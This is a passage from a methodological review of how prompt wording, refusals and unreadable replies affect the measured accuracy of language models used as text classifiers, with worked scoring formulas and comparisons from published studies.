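On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20–30% on average across the minimal prompts and by only 2–3% across the instruction prompts. Average accuracy was just 3% higher with instructions, so their main benefit was consistency. The minimal prompts for these questions already listed the possible answers, so listing them was not enough, and the model also needed to be told what to do with them.

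Pecher and colleagues also tested whether minimal prompts affect only the model's output or also the processing before it. They trained a separate classifier to predict the correct label from the numbers inside each layer of the model. On film reviews and news topics, this classifier did almost equally well with both kinds of prompt, so the information was present in the model but missing from its output. On multiple-choice questions, the classifier was about 10% less accurate with minimal prompts, so a vague prompt can also impair the model's internal processing on harder tasks.

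### News topics and added examples

Instructions did not always help. On AG News, a dataset of news stories about world affairs, sports, business and technology, every model did better with minimal prompts. LLaMA 3.2 3B and LLaMA 2 13B also did worse with instructions on the other two labelling datasets, and their accuracy sometimes varied more. These problems occurred mostly in the versions without instruction tuning.

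Pecher and colleagues suggest that small or old models may handle long instructions poorly, or that the models may have been trained on the AG News data. The minimal prompts for AG News may also be less vague than the others. People would naturally complete "This topic is about" with a word such as "sports", but few would complete "All in all, the film was" with "negative". If so, the AG News prompt indicated what kind of answer to give, even without an instruction.

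Adding two examples of each label gave the most consistent improvement with both kinds of prompt. This fits the underspecification explanation, because examples show the model what the task is and which words to use. Instruction tuning also helped, and combining it with examples removed most of the variation. However, classification with examples in the prompt is no longer zero-shot.

Adding examples to a prompt can also reduce accuracy. When Mu and colleagues added one example per label to GPT-3.5's prompt, accuracy fell on four of six tasks, including by 10.7 points on rumour stance. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. With a standard prompt that included examples, it answered "yes" in 304 of 308 cases, and about half of those answers were wrong. Its performance recovered with a simpler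 prompt.

### What full instructions leave unexplained

Other evidence supports the view that some measured sensitivity comes from the experiment rather than the model. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 prompts on seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini. On a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2 9B's accuracy across the prompts was 28 points when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers, but 0.5 points when another model judged its written answers.

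A very large gap in accuracy between prompts can suggest a problem with reading labels from the model's replies. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on film-review sentiment differed by 91.6 points between its best and worst prompts, so its worst accuracy was at most 8.4%. Random guessing would get about half of the reviews right, so most of the replies to the worst prompt probably contained no readable label.

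When Hua and colleagues had people check a sample of the written answers, on 27% of the questions at least one of the 12 prompts still changed whether the answer was right. On a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found the same pattern in 13 models answering factual and mathematical questions. Rewording usually changed accuracy only modestly, but the share of questions whose answers switched between right and wrong reached more than 23%.

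*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) most clearly challenges the idea that underspecification fully explains why wording changes the model's answers. Liu wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning for sorting questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person, a location or a number. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on 500 questions ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% across the prompts. The best and worst prompts both listed all six answer types, but the best told the model to "examine the meaning of the question" and identify the answer type, while the worst asked what kind of answer someone who asked the question would expect.

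These prompts meet Pecher and colleagues' standard for a full instruction, but they name the question types without defining them. "What is a fossil?" could fit either "entity" or "description", and a slight change in wording might make the model switch between them. Definitions might have reduced the range, though Liu did not test this. Labels varied much less when the task was to judge the truthfulness of political statements, which relies more on factual knowledge. Taking a majority vote over 10 prompts raised accuracy on the question types by about 9%, but cost ten times as much.

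Models can also react differently to the same rewording. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), four small open models had to flag texts that broke a content policy. Rewording the policy instruction cut Llama 3.1 8B's false alarm rate on one test from 97% to 49%, while Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 21% to 24%.

Underspecified prompts and poor methods of reading answers therefore seem to explain the largest differences, including many of those above 50 points. They don't explain all of the 5-to-25-point differences that remain when the prompt states the task and the labels. Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that studies with well-specified prompts, including Salinas and Morstatter's, also found large effects. Pecher and colleagues' experiment tested complete rewrites of a prompt, not small edits such as an added space, and used models with at most 13 billion parameters.

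### Larger models in 2026

Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, measured how rewording affected Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompts were fully specified, with a detailed definition of a concept such as protest, and the model had to include each text, exclude it, or call it indeterminate.

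The researchers reworded some definitions without changing their rules and, separately, replaced each definition with a competing one from published research. Competing definitions can justify different labels. A demonstration by a dozen people outside a school is a protest under a definition that requires at least three participants, but not under one that requires at least 50. The table shows the percentage of labels that changed.

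| Concept | Reworded, Gemma | Reworded, Qwen | Reworded, Sonnet | New definition, Gemma | New definition, Qwen | New definition, Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 5.6 | 8.7 | 12.0 | 39.5 | 44.1 | 47.1 |
| Assassination | 11.7 | 15.2 | 12.1 | 53.7 | 40.3 | 48.6 |
| Terrorism | 13.8 | 10.9 | 13.9 | 41.1 | 22.1 | 38.8 |
| Hate speech | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Climate contrarianism | 7.6 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 19.9 | 30.4 | 21.0 |
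| Fake news | 9.7 | 4.9 | 22.2 | 17.2 | 14.3 | 61.0 |

In every row, rewording the prompt changed fewer labels than changing the definition did, which suggests that the models were applying the definitions they received. Rewording still changed more than one label in ten in several cases. The researchers deliberately chose borderline cases for many of the texts about protests and assassinations, so an ordinary collection would probably show smaller changes. The figures for hate speech are low, but a change in 1.4% of all labels is large when no model labelled more than 3.3% of the texts as hate speech under any definition.

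Wording explains little of Sonnet's 22.2% for fake news. The researchers sent it up to 50 texts per request, and it tended to give every text in a batch the same label. With the original wording, it called four of the twelve batches indeterminate and excluded the rest, while with both rewordings it excluded everything. When the researchers sent one of the four indeterminate batches again with the original wording, all 50 labels changed.

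Mamaev and colleagues also reran some of Sonnet's other prompts unchanged. On protests, 5.0% of the labels changed in the rerun, compared with 12.0% after rewording, so the wording probably had an effect of its own. On assassinations, 12.2% changed in the rerun and 12.1% after rewording, so there is no sign of such an effect. The rerun covered only 182 labels, so both rerun figures are rough. Gemma and Qwen ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, and on four of the concepts a second computer system reproduced about 99% of their labels. The wording therefore likely caused nearly all of the change in those two models' labels after rewording.

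The study has no gold labels, so it can't show whether accuracy changed. *Brittlebench* (2026) measured accuracy on general benchmarks and found that typos and changes in spacing lowered even the largest models' accuracy by several points. The drop was about as large for Claude Opus 4.5 as for open models, although irrelevant text added to the prompt had a fairly small effect on it.

In Salinas and Morstatter's experiment, larger models were steadier, but later studies have not found a consistent pattern. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model varied by 2.8 points on film reviews, less than the 7-billion-parameter model that varied by 91.6. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, had 17 models label hate speech with four levels of instruction and found that some small models were steadier than large ones. However,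 the levels ranged from a bare request to detailed instructions with examples, so the prompts differed in information as well as wording.

Rerunning the unchanged prompt is an easy way to tell how much of a change in labels is due to wording. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 label about 60,000 news comments for toxicity twice with the same prompt, and 2.4% of the labels changed. If a new wording had changed 3% of the labels, the wording itself might have had almost no effect.

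## Scoring replies that contain no label

Suppose a researcher runs a prompt on 1,000 tweets and a program finds a valid label in 950 of the replies. Before calculating accuracy, the researcher has to decide whether to drop the other 50 tweets, count them as wrong, give them all a default label, ask the model again, or send them to a person. This choice can change which of two prompts has the higher accuracy.

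### Coverage and the range of possible accuracy

Coverage, *c*, is the share of all test texts that end up with a usable label. Let *a* be the accuracy on answered texts, meaning the share of those labels that match the gold label. Out of *N* texts, the model labels *cN* and gets *caN* right. If a share *m* of the remaining texts would get a correct label, accuracy over all the texts is

$$A = c\,a + (1-c)\,m$$

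Since *m* must lie between 0 and 1,

$$c\,a \;\le\; A \;\le\; c\,a + (1-c)$$

The lower end is the score if every missing label counts as wrong, and the upper end is the score if every missing label would have been right. At 95% coverage, the range is five percentage points wide. Each way of handling the missing labels puts a different value of *m* into the formula:

| What the researcher does | Value of *m* |
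|---|---|
| Drops the texts | *a* |
| Counts them as wrong | 0 |
| Gives them a default label | The share whose gold label is the default |
| Asks the model again | The share that get a correct label on the second try |
| Sends them to a person | The share that the person labels correctly |

Dropping the texts the model didn't label gives the right score for the whole test set only if the model would have been as accurate on them as on the texts it labeled. That is doubtful if it hedges on hard texts or refuses sensitive ones. Asking again or using a human reader lets the researcher measure *m* instead of assuming it, but the score then reflects both the model and the extra step.

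### Rescoring the 2024 sentiment results

In Amin and Schuller's test of 15 prompts, GPT-3.5 classified sentiment more accurately with the step-by-step prompt (80.2%) than with the plain Base prompt (77.9%). But the program could read only 89.6% of the step-by-step replies, compared with 97.5% of the Base replies.

The caption of their results table refers to the easy-to-parse examples and "their classification accuracy", which implies that accuracy covers only the parsed replies. The results support this reading. With the prompt about being fired, the program could read 81.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 78.7%. If the 78.7% were a share of all 1,000 tweets, GPT-3.5 would have been right on 96% of the readable replies, although a classifier trained for the task reached only 86.5%.

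If the missing labels count as wrong, the scores are

$$\text{step-by-step: } 0.896 \times 0.802 = 71.9\%, \qquad \text{plain: } 0.975 \times 0.779 = 76.0\%$$

The order reverses, and the plain prompt now leads by about 41 tweets. The next table gives the full range, in percent, for these two prompts and three others.

| Prompt | Readable | Accuracy on readable replies | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
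|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (Base) | 97.5 | 77.9 | 76.0 | 78.5 |
| Expert Detailed | 99.7 | 78.4 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| Step-by-step | 89.6 | 80.2 | 71.9 | 82.3 |
| Step-by-step, then asked to extract the label | 92.9 | 79.8 | 74.1 | 81.2 |
| Step-by-step with "I will be fired" | 81.8 | 78.7 | 64.4 | 82.6 |

The plain prompt's range of possible accuracy lies entirely inside the step-by-step prompt's, so we can't tell from these figures which prompt is better. If a coin toss had decided every missing label, both would be about 77% accurate. To be ahead even if all the plain prompt's missing labels had been correct, the step-by-step prompt would need correct labels for at least 66 of its 104 unlabelled tweets.

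Where the score falls in the range depends on what the 104 unreadable replies contain. A reply of "neutral" can't match any gold label in this test, so it moves the score toward the low end, while a correct label in the wrong place moves it toward the high end. Reading the replies would settle most of the uncertainty.

The follow-up request to extract the label produced 33 more readable labels and about 23 more correct ones, but the lowest possible accuracy with the follow-up was still below the plain prompt's. The follow-up also changed some labels that were already readable, so a researcher might do better to keep the readable labels and ask again only about the other replies.

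### When most of the missing texts belong to one class

In an invented suicide-screening test, 100 of 1,000 forum posts come from people at risk. The model refuses to label 70 of those 100 posts but only 20 of the other 900. It answers "yes" for 24 of the remaining 30 at-risk posts and "no" for 6. For the remaining 880 posts from people not at risk, it answers "no" 862 times and "yes" 18 times.

The model identified only 24 of the 100 people at risk, but neither accuracy nor unweighted average recall (UAR) shows this when calculated only on the answered posts. Accuracy on those posts is 886 out of 910, or 97.4%. Recall is 80% for "yes" and 98% for "no", which gives a UAR of 89%.

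| Handling of the 90 refusals | Accuracy | At-risk posts found |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 97.4% | 24 of 30 |
| Count them as wrong | 88.6% | 24 of 100 |
| Label them "no" | 90.6% | 24 of 100 |
| Label them "yes" | 95.6% | 94 of 100 |
| Send them to a person who makes no mistakes | 97.6% | 94 of 100 |

If refusals count as wrong, the model is less accurate than a program that always answers "no", which would score 90%. Labelling every refusal "yes" works well here because 70 of the 90 refused posts are from people at risk. It also adds 20 false alarms, which a person could avoid by reading the 90 refused posts instead of all 1,000.

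A researcher can detect this pattern by calculating coverage separately for each class. If *cᵢ* is the coverage of class *i* and *rᵢ* the recall on its answered texts, the recall *Rᵢ* over the whole class lies in the range

$$c_i\,r_i \;\le\; R_i \;\le\; c_i\,r_i + (1-c_i)$$

For the at-risk posts, coverage is 30%, so recall lies between 24% and 94%. For the other posts, recall lies between 95.8% and 98.0%. Overall accuracy lies between 88.6% and 97.6%, a range that barely reflects the uncertainty for the at-risk group, which matters most.

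Dropping the refusals would also distort any estimate of how common risk is. The model answered "yes" for 42 of the 910 posts it labelled, or 4.6%, while the true share is 10%. Dropping refusals could also make the estimate too high. In Ghanadian and colleagues' 2023 study, for example, none of the inconclusive replies at the lowest temperature concerned high-risk users.

### How researchers detect refusals

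*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to detect refusals in a chatbot's replies. One is keyword search, which looks for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I am sorry". It takes little computation, but in a labelling study it would flag "I cannot see any sign of risk, so no" even though that reply gives a clear answer. It would also miss replies that give no answer, such as "That sounds very painful".

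A trained detector is a small classifier that has learned from examples of refusals. Ready-made detectors learned from general collections of examples, so they may miss refusals worded in a way specific to one system. In the third method, a second chat model judges whether each reply is a refusal. This handles unusual wording better but costs more to run.

Goh and colleagues tested refusal detectors on two chatbots that responded in different styles and found the model judge most effective. They recommend checking any detector against human labels. If the two disagree, the problem may be the humans' definition of a refusal, since people can reasonably differ on what counts as one.

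Partial refusals often cause such disagreement. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) asked three models to write harmful text about 41 groups of people. They counted a reply as a partial refusal if it followed the instruction but added a disclaimer, ethical considerations or elements of a refusal.

The researchers first made a keyword list from each model's most frequent replies, which identified about 72% of all replies as full refusals. Each model then sorted its own remaining replies into refusals, partial refusals and compliance. The whole procedure had an average F1 of 92.5% when compared with two human annotators' labels for 500 replies. If that sample resembled the full collection, the keyword list had already classified about 360 of the 500 as full refusals, so the score is a weaker measure of accuracy on the harder cases.

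The reply "Yes. Please consider calling 988" is a partial refusal under this definition, but it counts towards coverage in a labelling study because it contains a label.

Khorramrouz and Levy also found that refusals depended on which group the request was about. Among religions, all three models refused most often when the request was about Jews or Muslims and least often when it was about Taoists. These were requests to write harmful text, and a model may not show the same pattern when it only has to label such text. If it did, dropping refusals from a hate-speech study would remove more of the texts about some groups than about others.

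### A 2026 study that removed refusals

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models improve or draft social media posts and measured whether the opinion in the text shifted. The models sometimes refused to edit original texts that contained hate speech or other offensive content. The researchers removed these cases "to avoid biasing our results".

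They found that a model judge detected refusals better than keywords did. Llama 3.1 70B assessed every reply twice, and a single "yes" marked the reply as a refusal. This rule catches more refusals than a single assessment would, but it also gives the judge two chances to flag a reply wrongly. Such errors seem to have been rare, because the judge flagged only 0.07% of one model's replies in the drafting task.

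The share of replies flagged as refusals ranged from 0.07% to 1.11% in the drafting task and from 0.32% to 8.89% in the improvement task. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had the highest rate in both. Its 8.89% may include replies that weren't refusals in the usual sense, because the judge was also instructed to flag empty replies and gibberish.

Removing the refusals made sense for this study, since a refusal contains no edited post whose opinion could be measured, but it limits the results to the posts that each model edited. For eight of the nine models, this removed less than 2% of replies in both tasks, too few to change an average much. For gpt-oss-20b, it removed about one in eleven replies in the improvement task, probably including the replies to many of the most offensive posts.

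A similar loss could do more damage in a study of hate speech, where offensive posts are the ones the study is trying to find. Suppose 10% of the posts are hateful and the model refuses 8.89% of all posts. If every refusal falls on a hateful post, only about one in nine hateful posts remains in the results.

### Penalties for wrong guesses

Counting every missing label as wrong gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of scoring teaches models to guess. A model with a probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing scores higher even when the model is probably wrong. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

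Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, guessing pays when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 3 raises this threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy over all questions. But GPT-5-thinking-mini made 49 fewer errors per 100 questions and gave two fewer correct answers, so it scores higher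 under any penalty above 2/49 of a point (about 0.04) per error.

Classification with two labels needs a larger penalty for wrong answers than factual recall does, because a random "yes" or "no" is right half the time, while a random guess at a birthday is right once in 365 times. A model that picks the label it considers more likely is at least 50% sure, so a penalty of 1 gives it no reason to abstain. With *K* labels, the penalty must exceed 1/(*K* − 1) before abstaining can score better on average than answering.

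The penalty for a wrong label also affects the comparison of the 2024 sentiment prompts. If an unreadable reply earns 0 points, the plain prompt scores higher as long as the penalty is below about 1.1 points. Above that, the step-by-step prompt scores higher, because it gave about 38 fewer wrong labels. The right penalty depends on how the researcher will use the labels, and it may differ between classes. In suicide screening, for example, missing a person at risk should carry a far larger penalty than a false alarm.

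In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt. They tested this on four models with the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows scores out of 1. The last column is for a prompt that stated the scoring rule, without the consistency check.

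| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score with penalty of 1 | Score with penalty and check | Score with penalty stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every penalised score, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Stating the rule also helped all four models, and for Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 it helped about as much as the check. But stating the rule alone didn't make the models cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores and would have done better by never answering.

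Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold in real requests, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. This objection is weaker for labelling studies, because the researcher writes the prompt and can easily include a threshold.

### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions with no answer options. Its "hallucination rate" takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and gives the percentage that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. The same calculation on the SimpleQA figures gives about 99% for o4-mini and 33% for GPT-5-thinking-mini.

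GPT-6.2 Astra's rate at maximum effort was 59% in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In late October, the firm had reported 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. Effort settings control how much a model reasons before it answers, so they could account for part of the difference between models.

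Rates can also change quickly between one company's models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy.

A model with a high rate can still be accurate. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on the same test. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and has a rate of 59% gets about 24% of all questions wrong, the same share as a model that answers 20% correctly and has a rate of 30%.

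*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a wrong answer need not come from random guessing, since models can repeat common human misconceptions. If a model is fully confident in such an answer, a penalty can't make it abstain.

Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience Index rewards correct answers and penalises wrong answers but not refusals. A score of 0 means equal numbers of right and wrong answers, as it would with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The broader Intelligence Index gives accuracy on the test a weight of 10% and avoiding wrong answers a weight of 5%, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

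With these weights, a guess can need a higher chance of being right to raise the score than it does with a penalty of 1. If a model answers half the questions correctly and a quarter incorrectly, one more guess would raise its score only if that guess had more than a two-in-three chance of being right.

The test measures recall of facts, so these rates don't predict how often a model will decline to label a tweet, but they show that models can differ greatly in how readily they answer when they don't know. If models differ as much on a labelling task, a scoring rule that ignores abstentions could easily favour one model over another.

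### Requiring a label for every text

Some studies need a label for every text, for instance to track public opinion from week to week. If the model abstains more often in some weeks than in others, the remaining texts may no longer be comparable. Requiring a label brings coverage to 100%, so accuracy is a single number rather than a range, and the researcher doesn't have to choose a penalty. Forced answers can also contain some useful information, as they did on the logic puzzles that Ling and colleagues' models had first skipped.

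A researcher who wants the overall share of a class can correct for errors in forced labels. Suppose the model answers "yes" for a share *q* of the texts, and a hand-labelled random sample gives its recall on each class. The true share of "yes" is then

$$\pi = \frac{q + R_{\text{no}} - 1}{R_{\text{yes}} + R_{\text{no}} - 1}$$

If 24% of the labels are "yes" and recall is 80% for "yes" and 90% for "no", the true share of "yes" is 0.14/0.70, or 20%. The correction works only if the sample resembles the other texts, and it becomes unstable when the two recalls add up to little more than 1. It also does not identify which individual labels are wrong.

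Forcing an answer makes less sense if a person is available to read the uncertain texts, because a suicidal post with a forced "no" may never reach that person. To avoid this, the prompt can require a label and ask, in a separate field, whether a person should check it. After testing on hand-labelled texts whether the flags pick out the errors, the researcher can score all the labels from a run or only the unflagged ones.

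## Comparing models fairly when wording matters

Two researchers who score missing labels in the same way can still disagree about which model classifies tweets better if they use different prompts. Giving every model the same prompt can also be unfair, because the prompt may suit one model better than another. In Atreja and colleagues' experiment, label definitions suited GPT-3.5 but not PaLM 2.

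The texts, gold labels, permitted answers, any definitions, and the treatment of missing labels must be the same for all models. Otherwise the models are doing different tasks. The program that reads the replies must also work equally well for each model. When Hua and colleagues ranked four open models under each of their prompts, the average rank correlation between prompts (1 means the same order every time) was 0.30 when they scored answers by probability and 0.92 when they used a model as judge. Most of the changes in ranking therefore came from how they read the answers.

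### Three ways to handle the wording

Giving every model the same prompt shows how well each one does with that wording. This is the right comparison if the wording can't change, for instance because a study must reuse an official coding manual word for word.

To compare models using tuned prompts, the researcher tries several wordings on each model, picks the wording that works best for that model, and then scores the models on new texts. This method suits a team that will choose one model and write its own prompt for it.

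In a comparison that uses many prompts, the researcher tests every model with a set of wordings and reports the average and spread of its results. These estimate how the model will do with a wording it hasn't been tested with.

Let *Aₘⱼ* be the accuracy of model *m* with prompt *j* on the test texts, and *Tₘⱼ* its accuracy on separate tuning texts. With *J* prompts, the three scores are

$$\text{shared} = A_{m1}, \qquad \text{tuned} = A_{mj^*} \text{ with } j^* = \arg\max_j T_{mj}, \qquad \text{average} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} A_{mj}$$

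The accuracies in the next table are invented. Suppose that prompt 2 also did best on the tuning texts for both models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 84 | 80 |
| Prompt 2 | 85 | 90 |
| Prompt 3 | 83 | 71 |
| Prompt 4 | 84 | 75 |
| Shared prompt (prompt 1) | 84 | 80 |
| Tuned prompt | 85 | 90 |
| Average (range) | 84 (83–85) | 79 (71–90) |

Model A does better when both models use prompt 1 and on the average across prompts, but model B does better with tuned prompts. If the researcher had chosen prompt 2 as the shared prompt, model B would have done better in that comparison too. Model B is the better choice only for someone who can test prompts in advance.

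In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) recommended using the best prompt's score when building a particular application and the average across prompts when presenting a new model. They also proposed a combined score, which multiplies the best accuracy by one minus the gap between best and average. Model A would get 0.85 × 0.99 = 0.84 and model B 0.90 × 0.89 = 0.80. The formula's balance between best and average is only a convention, so the two separate numbers are more informative.

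*Same Question, Different Answers* adds a stricter measure, the share of questions a model gets right under every wording. This would work well for labelling. The opposite measure, the share right under at least one wording, would be too lenient, because a model guessing at random between two labels would get 99.9% of the texts right at least once in ten prompts.

A tuned prompt needs to be tested on texts that weren't used to choose it, because the best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher tests each on a different set of 200 texts. The standard error of each score is about 3.2 points, and the highest of the 20 scores will be about 76% on average. Reporting that score would overstate the prompt's accuracy by about six points. Testing all the prompts on the same texts reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it.

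### How often models swap places

Mizrahi and colleagues tested 16 open models on 25 tasks, with an average of about 200 instructions per task. Another model wrote the instructions, and people checked them. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 with one instruction and ninth with another. The rankings for those two instructions differed more than for any other pair they found for the task, and they scored each instruction on only 100 examples, so the result exaggerates the effect of a typical change in wording. Averages over all the instructions are better evidence. On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B tied for first at 74% when each had its best instruction, but they averaged only 17% and 15% over all the instructions.

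Those models date from 2023 or earlier. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) compared six newer ones on seven benchmarks. They tested the standard prompt from HELM, a public leaderboard, and four other methods, two of which used software to optimise the prompt on separate data. Scoring each model with its best method changed the ranking on five of the seven benchmarks. Some of these changes are too small to trust. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with the standard prompt, and Claude led by 80.6% to 78.4% with the best methods, but each score has a margin of error of about three points.

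On calculations from patients' notes, however, o3 Mini led Claude by 34.0% to 21.0% with the standard prompt, but Claude scored 35.3% and o3 Mini 34.7% when each used the best of five prompting methods. Step-by-step reasoning explains most of this change. Asking for it raised average accuracy across all models and benchmarks from 61.4% to 66.2%, and the optimising software added only 0.1 points more. Since o3 Mini reasons before it answers even without being asked, the standard prompt had put the other models at a disadvantage. Aali and colleagues apparently chose the best method by its test score, which slightly inflates every model's result.

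Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, used software to rewrite the prompt for each of five anonymous models from 2024. They compared the models' rankings before and after with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse. Tau averaged 0.23 over eight tasks. But on the task closest to ordinary labelling, which sorted requests to a digital assistant into three categories, tau was 0.95 and tuning hardly affected any model. The individual figures are rough because the researchers ran each optimisation once and, with five models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers tau by 0.2.

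*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found less change in rankings. Rewording benchmark questions lowered most models' scores but largely preserved their order. The results are compatible, because two models swap places only if rewording shifts one score relative to the other by more than the gap between them. A 20-point lead on a simple labelling task would probably hold with any sensible prompt, but a two-point lead could depend on which prompt the researcher happened to write.

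### Unequal tuning in the 2023 ChatGPT study

A researcher can also make one model look better than the others by tuning the prompt for that model alone. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested this with embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers. Giving one model its best prompt and the others their default prompts changed that model's place on a leaderboard.

In the 2023 comparison, the trained classifiers got nearly all the tuning. For each task, Amin and colleagues had software try 100 configurations of the RoBERTa classifier, which differed in the number and size of the layers, the learning rate and the training algorithm. It kept the one that did best on a set of development texts: 2,000 for personality, 6,270 for suicide and almost 160,000 for sentiment. The Word2Vec classifier got 20 attempts. For ChatGPT, the researchers adjusted the prompt's wording by hand until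 it gave usable answers. They don't say how many wordings they tried or on which texts.

Most of these differences favoured RoBERTa. Its 100 attempts probably brought it close to its best, whereas the researchers chose ChatGPT's prompt because it produced labels, not because the labels were accurate. RoBERTa had also seen labelled examples, so it could learn rules that weren't in the prompt, such as the cutoff between low and high openness, or that any post from the "depression" forum counts as suicidal. It also could not lose points by answering "neutral".

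If the researchers adjusted the prompt wording while looking at test texts, ChatGPT's score is slightly too high. The test collections were public, so ChatGPT's training data may have included some of the texts, which could also have raised its score.

Amin and colleagues deliberately compared ChatGPT with models trained on labels, because they wanted to know whether a general model could match a specialised one. The unequal tuning is a flaw, but they could hardly have avoided it. At 30 requests an hour, trying 100 wordings on 2,000 texts would have taken about nine months. Even ten wordings on 200 texts would have taken 67 hours, longer than the whole test. Because the tuning was unequal, ChatGPT's lead of two tweets on sentiment is no evidence that either model was better. RoBERTa's lead of about 23 posts on suicide is stronger evidence, but better wording or a few examples of the labelling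 rule might have narrowed the gap.

### Texts that divide people as well as models

All these comparisons count a label as wrong if it differs from the gold label. Nakamura and colleagues question that standard. They took one yes-or-no task from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a text concerns taxes or uses moral rhetoric, and drew 100 texts for each. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the texts using the same instructions as three human coders, who were the paper's authors. Another 165 people, hired online, each labelled 20 texts from one task.

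The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The three coders' alpha ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. The table shows averages for the seven tasks on which they agreed more and the seven on which they agreed less.

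| | Human coders with one another | Models with human coders (all except Mistral 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with more human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Tasks with less human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The people hired online agreed with the three coders less than the models did on both groups of tasks.

Models also had trouble with the same texts as people. On the tasks with more human agreement, the models matched the third coder on about 89% of texts when the other two coders chose the same label, and on 66% when those two disagreed.

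Clearer rules reduced the disagreement in the one task where Nakamura and colleagues tested them, which concerned an adversary's domestic politics. They wrote more explicit definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases, and the coders' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. The coders had helped write the new rules, which may account for part of the gain, but several recent models that were given only the instructions also reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the longer instructions.

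To test how prompt wording affected the labels, Nakamura and colleagues report in an appendix that they switched six parts of the prompt on and off, which gives 2⁶ = 64 prompts, and ran all of them on every text with seven open models. If a share *p* of the prompts produces "yes" for a text, the chance that two randomly chosen prompts disagree is 2*p*(1 − *p*). On the tasks with more human agreement, this chance averaged 4% for gpt-oss-20b on texts where the three coders agreed and 17% on texts where they didn't. Five other models were also less stable on texts where the coders disagreed. Mistral 7B was the exception, with unstable labels on both kinds of text.

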